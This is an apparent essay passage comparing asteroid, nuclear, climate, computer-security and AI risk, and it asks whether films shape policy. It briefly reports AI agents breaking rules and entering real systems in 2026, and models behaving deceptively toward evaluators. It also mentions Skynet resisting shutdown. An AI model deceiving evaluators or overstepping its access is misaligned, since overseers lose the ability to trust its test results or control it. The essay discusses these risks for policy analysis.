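| Nuclear war, 1983 | Two destroyed cities and large arsenals | Agreed on the destruction, divided on policy | A freeze or deterrence, both disputed |
| Climate change, 2004 | Measured warming | Broad agreement that people were causing it | Cutting emissions, at high cost and in many countries |
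| Computer break-ins, 1983 | Actual break-ins | Specialists agreed that systems were vulnerable | Security rules for government computers |
| Catastrophic AI risk, 2026 | Agents that broke rules and entered real systems | Divided on how likely a catastrophe is | Partial and disputed |

Astronomers can count craters to estimate how often large objects hit a planet. Chapman estimates that an object wider than 1 km hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The comet that hit Jupiter also showed people a full-scale collision without hurting anyone, and left a mark the size of the Earth in the planet's clouds. The AI break-ins of 2026 were not a full-scale example of what people fear, and nobody can watch one from a safe distance.

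A film can prompt people to consult experts, but it can't make the experts agree. Experts took time to agree about asteroids. In 1988, organizers of a scientific conference initially rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present-day danger, and the journal *Science* later declined to send another out for review. But by 1990 the estimates of how many objects were out there were robust. Someone who saw *Armageddon* in 1998 and asked an astronomer whether asteroids were dangerous would have heard that they were, but that the film was preposterous and the yearly risk was tiny. Someone who asks AI researchers about *The Terminator* will get answers that range from a serious chance of extinction to no risk worth worrying about.

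The difference in remedies weakens the analogy most. As Chapman told Congress in a 1998 statement that Southwest Research Institute published, the first thing to do about asteroids is find out whether one is coming. The Spaceguard committee expected its telescopes to find three-quarters of the dangerous objects, and none of these was likely to be on a collision course. If so, the remaining risk would come only from the objects still undiscovered:

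remaining risk = (1 − 0.75) × original risk = one quarter of the original risk

Most of the benefit therefore comes from looking for asteroids. This is fortunate, because Ord found that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, so it is a thousand times harder to push aside. By the time of his interview, astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 km across.

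Testing AI systems is the nearest equivalent to searching for asteroids with telescopes, but a good result is less reassuring. Some AI models have behaved deceptively towards their evaluators, whereas an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the tests have to start again. Slowing down AI development would cost companies money and might help their rivals, while a telescope search doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

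AI resembles nuclear weapons and climate change more than asteroids or computer security, in that rival countries have to act together and the remedy is expensive or disputed. Films about nuclear war and climate change affected viewers' feelings but had little visible effect on policy. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and *WarGames* offers a more encouraging comparison for anyone who wants to use a film to influence policy. An official who has seen Skynet's operators fail to shut it down could ask how long it would take to shut down a particular AI system, and engineers could find out.
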